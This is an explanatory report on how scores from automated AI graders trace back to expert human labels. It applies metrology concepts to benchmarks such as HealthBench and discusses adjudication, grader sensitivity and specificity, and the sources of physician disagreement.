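# Calibration chains from expert human judgment to automated AI graders

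## What a calibration chain is and what its links are in AI grading

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI models. When each task has one right answer, a short program can score the answers. Essays and medical advice have no answer key, so many benchmarks use a *grader*, an automated system that scores the outputs of another model (the *evaluated model*). Some graders are *judges*, which are language models prompted to score or compare outputs. Others are *reward models*, which developers train on human preferences to give an output a numerical score.

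A *calibration chain* is the series of comparisons leading to a reported score. The idea comes from metrology, the science of measurement. AI graders make mistakes, so their builders compare a sample of the verdicts with labels from people. People also make mistakes and disagree, so the more careful projects have experts settle the conflicts.

### One score, traced back

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues at Northwestern University (2026) report in *Does the Citation Matter?* that Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above the search results, earned 38.2% of the available points on a set of health questions. They took the questions and the criteria for a good answer from HealthBench, a benchmark that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. OpenAI still uses HealthBench on its own models, according to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*.

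HealthBench has 5,000 realistic health conversations, each ending with a user message that the evaluated model must answer. OpenAI worked on them with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of similar design, reports that the physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion describes one thing an answer might contain and is worth between −10 and 10 points. Stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections earns 7 points in one conversation. Recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose loses 8 points.

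Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, set out the scoring rule. The grader decides for every criterion whether the answer meets it, and then

$$\text{score of a conversation} = \frac{\text{sum of points for the criteria met}}{\text{highest possible sum of positive points}}$$

A model's overall score is the average of its scores across conversations, cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose a conversation has criteria worth 7, 5, 3 and −8 points, and an answer meets all but the one worth 5. It scores (7 + 3 − 8)/15, or 13%. If the grader overlooks the harmful advice that the −8 criterion penalizes, the same answer scores 10/15, or 67%.

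HealthBench and the Northwestern study both use GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, as the grader. They use a model because it is faster and cheaper than a physician and can repeat the grading for every new model. The overviews alone needed 41,180 verdicts, which would take a physician about 17 working weeks at a minute each.

OpenAI collected 60,896 physician verdicts to test whether GPT-4.1's verdicts match those of physicians. The physician verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed the data in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* and counted 186 of the 262 physicians among the labellers, with a median of two per case. Arora and colleagues reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. The F1 for the label "met" is the harmonic mean of the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that physicians confirm and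 the share of physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader reproduces. Macro-F1 is the simple average of that figure and the corresponding one for "not met", so the rarer label counts as much as the more common one. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 cases and got 0.707, against 0.681 for physicians compared with one another. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, so matching their level of agreement is a modest standard.

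The check also covers only 34 "consensus" criteria, which are general and recur across many conversations. Of the 41,180 verdicts on the overviews, 35,028 (85%) concerned criteria that physicians had written for one particular conversation, and the check contains no physician labels for these. For most of the points in the 38.2% score, the grader's accuracy is therefore extrapolated from the consensus criteria. GPT-4.1 may judge the conversation-specific criteria just as well, and a concrete criterion about a drug dose may even be easier to judge than a general one about tone.

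### Calibration, reference, traceability and uncertainty

Metrologists have exact terms for this kind of tracing. The standard source is the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012) from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). It is the third edition of a dictionary that a joint committee of international bodies maintains. A kitchen scale can illustrate the main terms.

A cook puts a 500-gram brass weight on a scale and the display reads 508. The weight is the cook's *reference*. Its maker compared it with a more accurate weight, a laboratory compared that weight with an even more accurate one, and so on up to a national standard of mass.

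*Calibration*, in OIML's definition, has two steps. The first "establishes a relation" between the values of the standards and the readings of the instrument, with the uncertainties of both. Here the relation is that the scale reads 8 grams high at 500. The second step uses the relation to get from a reading to a result, so a bag of flour that reads 508 weighs 500. (Machine-learning researchers also call a model calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. That is a different sense of the word.)

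Turning a screw until the display shows 500 is *adjustment*, which OIML warns against confusing with calibration. AI developers often call both "calibration". *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) uses the word for a loop in which engineers modify a judge and compare it with the expert labels again, stopping when agreement no longer improves or reaches the level of agreement between people. The labels rightly stay fixed throughout, but in metrological terms this is repeated adjustment with a calibration after every round. Engineers who tune a judge on one set of labels should expect it to do somewhat worse on new ones, so the loop's last comparison probably overstates the judge's accuracy.

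A result has *metrological traceability* if a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" links it to a reference. Each calibration adds to the result's uncertainty. *Measurement uncertainty* is a "non-negative parameter characterizing the dispersion" of the values that people attribute to the measured quantity, based on the information they have. It is called *standard uncertainty* when expressed as a standard deviation. If the cook knows the brass weight only to within a gram, even careful weighing can't determine the weight of the flour more closely than that. OIML notes that uncertainty "necessarily increases along the sequence of calibrations", and that a traceable result may still be too uncertain for its purpose or contain a mistake.

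One problem with applying this vocabulary to AI grading is that OIML restricts measurement to quantities and excludes nominal properties, which have no magnitude, such as the colour of a paint sample. "Met" and "not met" look like nominal values, though one could argue that they have an order. The percentage of criteria met is certainly a quantity. ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft fourth edition, has a new chapter on nominal properties, with parallel terms such as "examination calibration" and "examination traceability". This draft has no authority as a standard, but it suggests that metrologists have no objection in principle to chains of yes/no labels. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the January session of the vocabulary's joint committee, list the relevance of uncertainty to AI classification among the lessons of a workshop.

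### The four links

In AI grading the chain has four links, from the top down:

1. In *expert adjudication*, experts resolve conflicting labels for an output into one. No higher reference stands above them.
2. *Gold labels* are the human labels against which builders check a grader. They come from *annotators*, people who label outputs independently, and may or may not have gone through adjudication.
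3. The *grader* comes next. Its builders calibrate it on a *calibration set*, outputs that carry both a gold label and a grader's verdict.
4. The *reported score* summarises the grader's verdicts on new outputs, which usually carry no human label at all.

HealthBench's published check compares GPT-4.1 with each physician's verdict separately, including contradictory verdicts on the same case, without any adjudication. Hisada and colleagues built all four links. Two physicians independently judged whether responses from a commercial model met the Japanese criteria, and a group centred on the paper's physician co-authors resolved the conflicts. This gave a gold set of 997 verdicts on 77 conversations for validating the grader, which then scored 18 models.

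Other projects can reuse a calibration set. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026), a pair of benchmarks for maternal and newborn health, come with 6,853 cases that carry HealthBench's physician labels, which anyone can use to test a candidate judge before trusting it. The paper cautions that the 872 prompts behind those labels also appear in one of the scored parts of the benchmark, so someone who picks a judge with the calibration set and then scores that part uses the same prompts twice.

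Some reliability checks in benchmark papers are not links in a calibration chain. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, compared its reference labels with the judgment of independent clinicians and found 91% agreement. To check the reliability of its AI judge, however, the team had five judges grade every run three times and reported how often they disagreed. Agreement among judges is good evidence that swapping one for another would change little, but they could all share the same error, and the check connects none of them to a human label. GPT-5.5 also voted on the reference labels, was one of the models tested, and served as judge for part of the scoring. The team argues that its vote was redundant in the 556 of 750 cases where the voting models were unanimous, but it could have mattered in the other 194.

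Traceability also requires documentation, because a reader cannot trace a score without a record of the judge's reliability, even if the score is accurate. According to *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), evaluators rarely measure this reliability systematically or report it beside benchmark results. The paper introduces software for doing so.

### Sensitivity, specificity and J

For a grader that answers yes or no, *sensitivity* is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and *specificity* is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects. Agnoli and colleagues give both figures for another grader in their study, HallOumi, a classifier that decides whether a web page supports the statement that cites it. Two people labelled 100 statements, and "correct" here means labelled as supported.

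| | HallOumi: supported | HallOumi: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 51 | 16 | 67 |
| Person: not supported | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

Sensitivity is 51/67, or 0.761, and specificity is 30/33, or 0.909. *Discrimination*, written J, combines them:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1 = 0.761 + 0.909 - 1 = 0.670$$

Equivalently, J is the acceptance rate among correct outputs (76.1%) minus the acceptance rate among incorrect ones (9.1%). A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader with a J of 0 accepts correct and incorrect outputs equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about which outputs are correct. The simplest such grader accepts everything. *Who judges the judges?* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI systems for legal compliance, describes a judge like this as "perfectly reliable and entirely invalid", because it gives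 the same verdict every time and never detects a violation.

HealthBench's macro-F1 does not determine J. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, 77% of the physicians' verdicts in the check were "met". At that rate, a lenient grader with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.50 and a strict one with sensitivity 0.75 and specificity 0.78 would both have a macro-F1 of 0.71. But their J values would be 0.40 and 0.53, and on the same responses the lenient grader would report 81% of criteria met and the strict one 63%. To tell whether a grader makes HealthBench scores too high or too low, readers need its sensitivity and specificity separately.

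### Random and systematic error

OIML defines error as the measured value minus a reference value, and divides it into two components. *Random error* "varies in an unpredictable manner" when someone repeats the measurement. *Systematic error* "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". Suppose the scale's display flickers with a standard deviation of 2 grams. The average of 100 independent readings has a standard deviation of 0.2 grams, but it still includes the 8-gram systematic error.

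The same thing happens with a grader. Suppose the cited pages really support 60% of a system's statements, and HallOumi grades them with the error rates above. On average it accepts

$$0.60 \times 0.761 + 0.40 \times 0.091 = 0.493$$

of them. With n independent statements, the random error of the reported share p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). That comes to 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 statements and 0.16 for 100,000. The gap of nearly 11 points between 49.3% and 60% is the same in both cases, so the larger sample only puts a tighter interval around the wrong number.

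Agnoli and colleagues ran into this problem with real data. The classifier HallOumi labelled 47.1% of 12,175 statements as supported, with a 95% interval of 46.1% to 48.2% that did not account for uncertainty about its error rates. Correcting for those error rates raised the estimate to 56.7%. The corrected interval was much wider, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction relied on only 100 hand-labelled statements.

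Systematic error does less harm in a comparison if it is the same for everything compared. A grader's *severity*, its constant tendency to score lower or higher than the reference, cancels when one score is subtracted from another, but an error that depends on some feature of the outputs does not. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a student wants to know whether a new prompt asking for plain writing improves an AI tool's feedback to its users. The judge rewards length (its scores correlate at 0.43 with response length), and plain writing is shorter. The judge's scores therefore show no benefit from a change that the student believes in, and grading more responses with the same judge would not remove the bias. Before dropping the new prompt, the student has people score a sample of the feedback and compares their scores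 with the judge's.

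## Expert adjudication as the top reference

The quality of the labels at the top of a calibration chain depends on who the experts were and how their opinions became one label.

### From several opinions to one label

A *single expert label* is one person's verdict. A *majority vote* is the verdict given by most of the experts who labeled an item independently. A program can count the votes without anyone looking at the item again. An *adjudicated label* is the verdict from experts looking at the item a second time because the first labels conflict.

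Adjudication normally starts with two or more experts who label every item without seeing each other's labels. Where they agree, their label stands. Projects differ in how they handle disagreements.

Some studies resolve disagreements between experts by adding a third grader instead of holding a discussion. In *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography* (2022), a comparison of cameras for photographing the retina, two ophthalmologists graded each image without knowing which camera took it or what grade the other had given. When they differed, a third ophthalmologist graded the image, and the median of the three grades became the label.

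Others have a senior person decide. The company behind *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* asks raters to write a reason beside each rating, and a senior expert settles conflicts. For serious disagreements, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. The written reasons help show whether someone overlooked a detail or whether two people read the criterion differently. When the same conflict recurs, the company rewrites the criterion.

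The most expensive procedure is discussion until everyone agrees. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) used it for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that doctors grade from photographs on a five-step scale. Three retina specialists graded every image independently, then discussed all the images they disagreed on, partly in writing and partly in live sessions.

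All of these procedures skip items on which the first two labellers agreed, so any error they both made stays in the reference. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) shows how this can favour the system under test. When the algorithm and a regional human grader agreed on the severity of an unadjudicated image, their grade became the reference, so any mistake they shared counted as correct for both.

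### What discussion added to a vote

Krause and colleagues' study was an early measurement of how a majority vote differs from an adjudicated label. Judged against the adjudicated grades, the three specialists working alone detected 74.4%, 74.6% and 82.1% of the cases of moderate or worse retinopathy. Their majority vote detected 88.1%, close to the 87% expected if their mistakes were independent. The specialists identified the other 25 of the 210 cases through discussion, and in 22 of those the majority had seen no retinopathy. Across all 1,813 images, they changed 113 of the majority's grades after discussion, 97 of them to a more severe grade.

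The choice of reference also changed how much the team's algorithms seemed to improve. The team measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an algorithm ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Against the majority vote, AUC rose from 0.952 for the oldest model to 0.986 for the newest. Against the adjudicated grades, it rose from 0.942 to 0.986, a gain about 30% larger.

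The specialists could not have discussed all 1.7 million training images, so they adjudicated only 3,737 for tuning the algorithm, plus the final test set. Metrologists similarly reserve their best standards for calibrating a few instruments that are then used for everyday measurements.

### An adjudicated set for a medical benchmark

For the gold set of JHealthBench-L, the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, Hisada and colleagues drew on eight physicians, two to a conversation. On the 911 items whose wording was the same for both, the two agreed 75.6% of the time before adjudication. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects this figure for chance. The labels split almost evenly between "met" and "not met", so two people guessing would agree about half the time:

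$$\kappa = \frac{0.756 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} \approx 0.51$$

The adjudicated labels matched one physician at a balanced F1 (another name for macro-F1) of 0.858 and the other at 0.898.

Those two figures would average about the same if the adjudicators had tossed coins, so their average is not evidence that the adjudication was good. The verdicts are yes or no, so every ruling on a conflict agrees with one physician and contradicts the other. If the agreed labels stand, the two physicians' average match with the final labels has to be (100% + 75.6%)/2, or 87.8%, and the average of 0.858 and 0.898 is 0.878. The figures do show that roughly 42% of the rulings favored one physician and 58% the other.

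A fairer test of a person leaves that person's judgments out of the reference. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared each of three physicians with a reference made from the other two, with a fourth adjudicating their conflicts. The physicians' macro-F1 averaged 0.904. The benchmark's automated grader scored 0.930, but its reference was the majority vote of all three physicians, so the scores don't show that the grader beat them.

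Hisada and colleagues used their adjudicated set to choose a grader from nine configurations of language models, by a rule that they had fixed beforehand. For each one they also computed the average difference between its conversation scores and those from the gold labels:

| Candidate grader | Balanced F1 | Average error in score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no thinking | 0.851 | −0.046 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | −0.087 |
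| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | 0.847 | −0.130 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 0.846 | −0.141 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, medium thinking | 0.825 | −0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no thinking | 0.824 | −0.192 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, low thinking | 0.820 | −0.109 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low thinking | 0.820 | −0.192 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | −0.219 |

All nine graders matched the gold labels better than the two physicians had matched each other (0.756). The right-hand column is more useful because it shows differences between graders with similar F1. Gemini at its default setting and Qwen without thinking are nearly tied on F1, but Gemini puts a typical score 13 points too low and Qwen only 5. The team chose Qwen as its main grader.

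Oddly, all nine err in the same direction. Language models may read criteria more strictly than physicians do, or these physicians may have been lenient. The physicians were also revising the criteria in the same session, so some may have judged a response by what they thought the criterion should say. There is no other reference to check the gold set against, so we can't separate these explanations.

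### Re-examining labels that two judges disputed

Adjudication can also repair an existing benchmark. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a verdict with probabilities and no text, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 990 items from three benchmarks. JudgeBench and RewardBench contain pairs of responses, each with a label for the better one. In HaluEval, the judge decides whether the supplied evidence supports an answer.

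On 163 items at least one judge contradicted the benchmark's label. A team member relabelled these and 20 undisputed controls without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. Claude Fable 5.1 did the same as a second pass, and an author decided the 39 items on which the two differed. The comparison between the judges moved by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points:

| Benchmark | Items | JEV minus GPT-6, original labels | JEV minus GPT-6, adjudicated |
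|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | −14.6 | −16.0 |
| RewardBench | 400 | −1.3 | −3.0 |
| HaluEval | 240 | +0.8 | −2.5 |

On HaluEval, both judges disagreed with the original labels on 26 items, and human adjudicators sided with the judges on 24 of them. Correcting the labels raised JEV's accuracy from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%, which put GPT-6 ahead. When judges are this accurate, wrong labels can make up most of their apparent errors. The labels in JudgeBench, which is about objective correctness, were much more reliable. Only two of its 84 disputed labels favoured the wrong response, though 21 items ended without a decision.

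Li and colleagues acknowledge how small their panel was. On RewardBench, the human and Claude agreed on only 58% of the 50 items, so a single author decided the other 21. The audit also included only 20 controls from the 827 items on which both judges had matched the label. It contradicted none of those 20 labels, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate as high as 14%. Such errors would affect both judges' accuracies but not the difference between them, because the judges gave the same answer on those items.

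### The argument for the top place

The case for using adjudicated labels as the top reference rests on the claims that experts know more than other labellers, that discussion removes their careless mistakes, and that the result is reproducible. The evidence for these claims is uneven.

Experts know more than other raters, and in machine translation this can change how systems are ranked. In 2020, crowd workers rated the Chinese-to-English entries in WMT, a yearly translation competition, and a mix of researchers and translators rated the English-to-German entries. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark every error in the same texts. The professionals' ranking of the systems correlated weakly with WMT's for English-to-German and negatively for Chinese-to-English. The professionals ranked one human translation from Chinese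 second of ten, although WMT's raters had put it last of nine.

WMT's crowd workers had compared each Chinese entry with a reference translation instead of the source text, so expertise was not the only difference between them and the professionals. But Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and professionals rate translations on the same seven-point scale. The professionals ranked the two human translations from Chinese first and second, while the crowd ranked them second and seventh.

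An expert in a subject may still lack skill with a grading scale. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* (2022), three retina specialists who had no training in grading screening images agreed unanimously on only 385 of 670 eyes. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who hold that expert intuition is valid where the environment has regularities to learn and the expert has practised with feedback. A retina specialist may get feedback by seeing how a patient's disease develops, but a physician who judges whether a chatbot's answer took enough account of context will probably never find out whether that judgment was right.

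Krause and colleagues had a retina specialist assign a cause to each of 193 conflicts between the adjudicated grades and the majority vote of three ophthalmologists. In 74 of them, the ophthalmologists had missed a lesion, usually a microaneurysm, which is a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Discussion should resolve most of these slips, because one grader can point out the lesion to the others. Most of the other conflicts were about what a visible mark was or how far the damage extended.

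HealthBench's criteria show what can happen without this step. Japanese physicians flagged 67 items during their review, and Hisada and colleagues traced about a third of the problems to the original benchmark. In a conversation about postpartum depression, an answer could earn 7 points for suggesting that the user split or skip doses of an antidepressant and lose 10 for the same advice, because HealthBench had merged the criteria of several physicians. Another criterion took away 8 points for telling the user what to do while an ambulance is on its way. A second reader can also miss problems. The language model that drafted the Japanese version had flagged the conflict over doses, but the first physician accepted the draft, and only a later reviewer asked for a change.

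The least tested claim is that the result is reproducible. None of these studies gave the same items to a second adjudication panel, and Krause and colleagues list a comparison of panels as future work. Their specialists found the official definitions ambiguous in places, for instance between moderate and severe disease, and resolved many conflicts by agreeing on more precise ones. Another panel could agree on different definitions. Even the study's own two adjudicated sets define diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, differently. One counts fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre and the other only those within one.

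The translation data give a rough idea of what a second group might do. Freitag and colleagues used two separate pools of six professionals, one to mark errors and the other to rate translations on the seven-point scale. The pools mostly agreed on the ranking of the systems, but their scores for individual segments had a rank correlation of only about 0.5. The different methods explain some of that disagreement. Even so, averages over many expert labels are probably much more reproducible than individual labels, and a calibration set needs the individual labels.

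Within one pool, the harshest rater of Chinese-to-English translations gave an average of 6.27 penalty points per segment and the mildest gave 3.50. This gap is wider than the one between the best machine translation (5.03) and the better human translation (3.43). The ranking of systems held because every rater scored all ten systems on the same documents, so differences in severity largely cancelled out. An absolute score would have depended a good deal on the rater.

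Deference is harder to detect. One of Krause and colleagues' three specialists began much closer to the final grades than the others, with a weighted kappa of 0.91 against 0.82 and 0.80. That specialist may have been the best grader or the most persuasive one, and the published figures fit either explanation. The same question arises in *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity* (2025), where a senior specialist resolved the conflicts between two junior graders every week. After eight meetings, the junior graders' kappa for severity had reached 0.91. They may have learned to recognize the disease better, or to grade like their senior. Their agreement on the area of retina without blood flow stayed moderate (an intraclass correlation of 0.49, where 1 is perfect), and discussion seems unable to remove some disagreements.

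A project can at least make deference visible by keeping the independent labels, recording who changed their mind and why, and having the most senior member speak last.

### A panel is not a physical standard

Even when a panel adjudicates well, the calibration chain ends in the judgment of a few people. Unlike the mass of a brass weight, which doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, an adjudicated label is only what those experts agreed on. A grader that matches the panel's labels perfectly therefore reproduces its mistakes too.

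The usual reply is that many measurements rely on agreed references. Metrologists call such a reference a *conventional quantity value*, a value that people agree to assign to a quantity for a given purpose. One example is the standard acceleration of free fall, 9.80665 metres per second squared. The World Health Organization assigns units of biological activity to reference batches of vaccines and hormones after many laboratories have tested them. Organisers of proficiency tests, in which laboratories all measure the same sample, often take the participants' consensus as the reference value.

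The reply rebuts the claim that a reference must be independent of human agreement, but it doesn't show that any particular panel is good enough. Reference batches are useful because laboratories everywhere can return to the same material, and because comparing their results shows how much those results vary. A published gold set like that of Hisada and colleagues also lets anyone test a new grader on the same items, but it doesn't show how much verdicts would vary between panels. A project could estimate that variation by having another panel adjudicate a few hundred of the same items from scratch and counting how often the verdicts differ. Until someone does that, the uncertainty at the top of the chain is unknown, and treating it as zero is a mistake.

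Some questions have a better reference than an expert panel. In Krause and colleagues' study, specialists judged macular edema from deposits visible in a flat photograph, although a proper diagnosis generally requires stereoscopic images or a scan that shows the retina in depth. For macular edema, the scan belongs at the top of the chain, with the panel one link below it.

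## What disagreement among annotators means

Adjudicators turn a split vote into a single label. Whether that label is more accurate than the votes it replaces depends on why the annotators disagreed. Sometimes annotators disagree even though none of them made a mistake.

### Slips, ambiguity and standards

Suppose two physicians grade chatbot answers on whether they direct the user to care with appropriate urgency. They could disagree because of a *slip*. For example, one physician might stop reading before the last line of an answer and miss the instruction to call an ambulance. She changes her verdict when her colleague points it out.

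Annotators could also disagree because the item or the criterion is *ambiguous*. For example, a user writes, "my reading was 180 this morning", and the chatbot suggests an appointment next week. One physician grading the reply assumes that 180 is a blood sugar level, for which a week's wait may be fine, while another assumes that it is blood pressure, for which a week may be too long. Each verdict is correct given how that physician interpreted the message.

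Annotators could also disagree because they have *different standards*. A healthy 30-year-old has mild chest pain after lifting weights, and the chatbot advises seeing a doctor if the pain lasts until tomorrow. Both physicians grading this advice read everything and understand it the same way, but only one accepts a tiny chance of missing a heart attack to spare many people a night in the emergency department.

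Only the slip is an ordinary error, because the physician who missed the last line would accept the corrected verdict as the reference value. The "180" case has no reference value until someone finds out what the user measured. In the chest pain case, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and examining the answer more closely won't settle that.

These categories are hard to tell apart in practice. The stricter physician may overestimate how often such pain is serious, and a statistic might change her mind. One way to classify a disagreement is to let the annotators read each other's reasons, then give them the missing context, and see whether they still disagree.

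The workshop paper *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls a task ambiguous when there is too little context to infer what the speaker meant, and vague when a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. More context would clarify the "180" message, but a vague criterion needs a better definition.

Researchers traditionally treated all annotator disagreement as noise, according to *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026). That changed with work such as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's 2019 study of whether one sentence follows from another, which traced apparent disagreement to real ambiguity in the text.

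### Definitional uncertainty

Metrologists have the same problem with physical quantities. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), a paper on measurement in chip manufacturing, gives the example of the width of a line on a chip, which could mean the width at the top, the width at the bottom, or some kind of average. Two instruments that measure different widths will disagree even if both work perfectly. According to the paper, a definition this loose "admits a range of correct values".

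The vocabulary's joint committee, JCGM, calls the resulting doubt *definitional uncertainty*. It arises because the definition of a quantity contains limited detail. It is the practical minimum uncertainty of any measurement of that quantity, and it changes whenever the description changes. Some of it nearly always remains. Kacker points out in *True value and uncertainty in measurement* that the description of an ordinary quantity is necessarily incomplete, because it specifies only the influences that matter significantly.

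Benchmark scores have definitional uncertainty too. Suppose a model's answers face 100 equally weighted criteria. On any reasonable reading 60 are met and 25 are not, and the other 15 depend on the reading. The score can then be anything from 60% to 75%. If every value in that range is equally likely, the standard uncertainty is the width of the range divided by √12:

$$\frac{75 - 60}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 4.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

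With more annotators, a majority vote would correct most slips, but it would not reduce this figure. Even a thousand annotators could show only how people divide over the 15 criteria, not which reading was intended. Rewriting the criteria would make the intended reading clear.

Differences in standards can be treated the same way if the definition of the score doesn't specify whose standards count. "The share of criteria that physicians consider met" could refer to emergency physicians in Japan or family doctors in Canada. Naming the group makes the quantity more specific, though physicians within that group may still disagree.

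### Why HealthBench's physicians disagreed

Arora and colleagues attributed the disagreement in HealthBench to many causes, including ambiguous criteria, ambiguous conversations and differences in risk tolerance. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to measure how much different sources contribute to it. They used the 60,896 physician verdicts from OpenAI's check of its grader. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0 and fitted a model in which each verdict is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the physician, an effect of the criterion and a remainder.

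| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Differences between physicians account for a small share of the variance. Their variance component is 0.0043, and its square root is 0.066, so a typical physician says "met" about 7 percentage points more or less often than average. When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the votes of seven outlying physicians, the share of split cases fell by only 0.06 points. Consistently harsh or lenient physicians therefore explain few of the splits.

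The physicians may still have different standards for particular criteria. When the two researchers added a term for how each physician treats each criterion, the share of variance attributed to the criterion halved and the unexplained share stayed the same. This suggests that physicians differ consistently in how they apply particular criteria, and that these differences account for perhaps 8% of the variance.

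The model has no term for the individual case, so the remainder includes variation that arises because some responses meet a criterion and others don't, even when every physician agrees. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore go too far in interpreting the whole remainder as noise in human judgment. Their terms come from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. *Pattern noise* is a person's own way of reacting to particular cases, and *occasion noise* is the variation in one person's verdicts from one day to the next.

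The split rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the variance comes from disagreement among physicians. For verdicts coded 0 and 1, the variance among physicians on the same case is half the probability that two of them disagree. That probability is about 22%, so the variance is about 0.11, or 61% of the total. Disagreement is therefore the largest component, but at least 20 of the remainder's 81.8 points must come from real differences between the responses.

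The more useful finding concerns missing information. In a separate process, physicians had tagged some of HealthBench's conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. Borgohain and Mariathas compared the split rates of 8,526 cases from these conversations:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Split | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (reference) |
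| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The odds of a split are the share of split cases divided by the share of unanimous ones. The odds with missing context (0.28/0.72) are 2.55 times the odds without uncertainty (0.132/0.868).

Genuine medical ambiguity made no difference. A plausible reason is that physicians who know the evidence is unsettled can agree that a good answer should say so, but when a fact is missing, each has to fill the gap alone. The split rates by topic fit this explanation, as they were lowest for criteria about hedging (19.2%) and highest for criteria about seeking context (30.0%).

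The tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in which cases split, and Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better-written conversations would leave most disagreement in place. That's true, but 3.4% makes the possible gain sound smaller than it is. If the cases with missing context split only as often as those without uncertainty, the overall rate in this set would fall from 19.2% to 13.3%, which removes three splits in ten. (This assumes that the missing context causes the extra splits.)

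The data can't show how many of the remaining splits are slips. No physician graded the same case twice, and 94.1% of cases had only two graders, so most splits are one against one. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are that inconsistent on HealthBench, much of the disagreement between them would also appear if one physician graded the same case twice.

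### When more than one answer is reasonable

A physician who sees that "180" could mean two things may consider both "met" and "not met" defensible, but she must pick one on the grading form. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where more than one rating is defensible, and they model how the forced choice affects the data.

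They start from the set of answers that each rater would endorse after careful thought: only yes, only no, or both. The vector θ* gives the share of raters with each set. An *error matrix* E turns these into the sets that raters actually report, slips included. A *forced-choice matrix* F then gives the probability that a rater with a certain set picks each single answer. The votes that a benchmark records are

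$$O = F\,E\,\theta^*$$

As an example, suppose 20% of raters consider only yes reasonable, 30% only no, and 50% both. One in ten of those who would endorse both overlooks the case for yes. Raters who see both sides pick yes 20% of the time when they have to choose. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.29\\0.71\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.2\\0&1&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0.1\\0&0&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.3\\0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

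The recorded vote is 29% yes and 71% no, although 70% of raters would accept yes on reflection. The vote would be the same if 29% considered only yes reasonable and 71% considered only no reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no slips, nobody can determine from forced choices alone which sets of answers raters consider reasonable unless the task is fully specified. One way to specify it fully is to add a "maybe" option and instruct raters to use it when both answers are reasonable.

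This matters for choosing a judge. A judge that rates both answers reasonable exactly as often as the raters do, but tends to pick yes when it has to choose one, will disagree with most of the recorded votes on this item. A judge that answers no to everything will match the majority.

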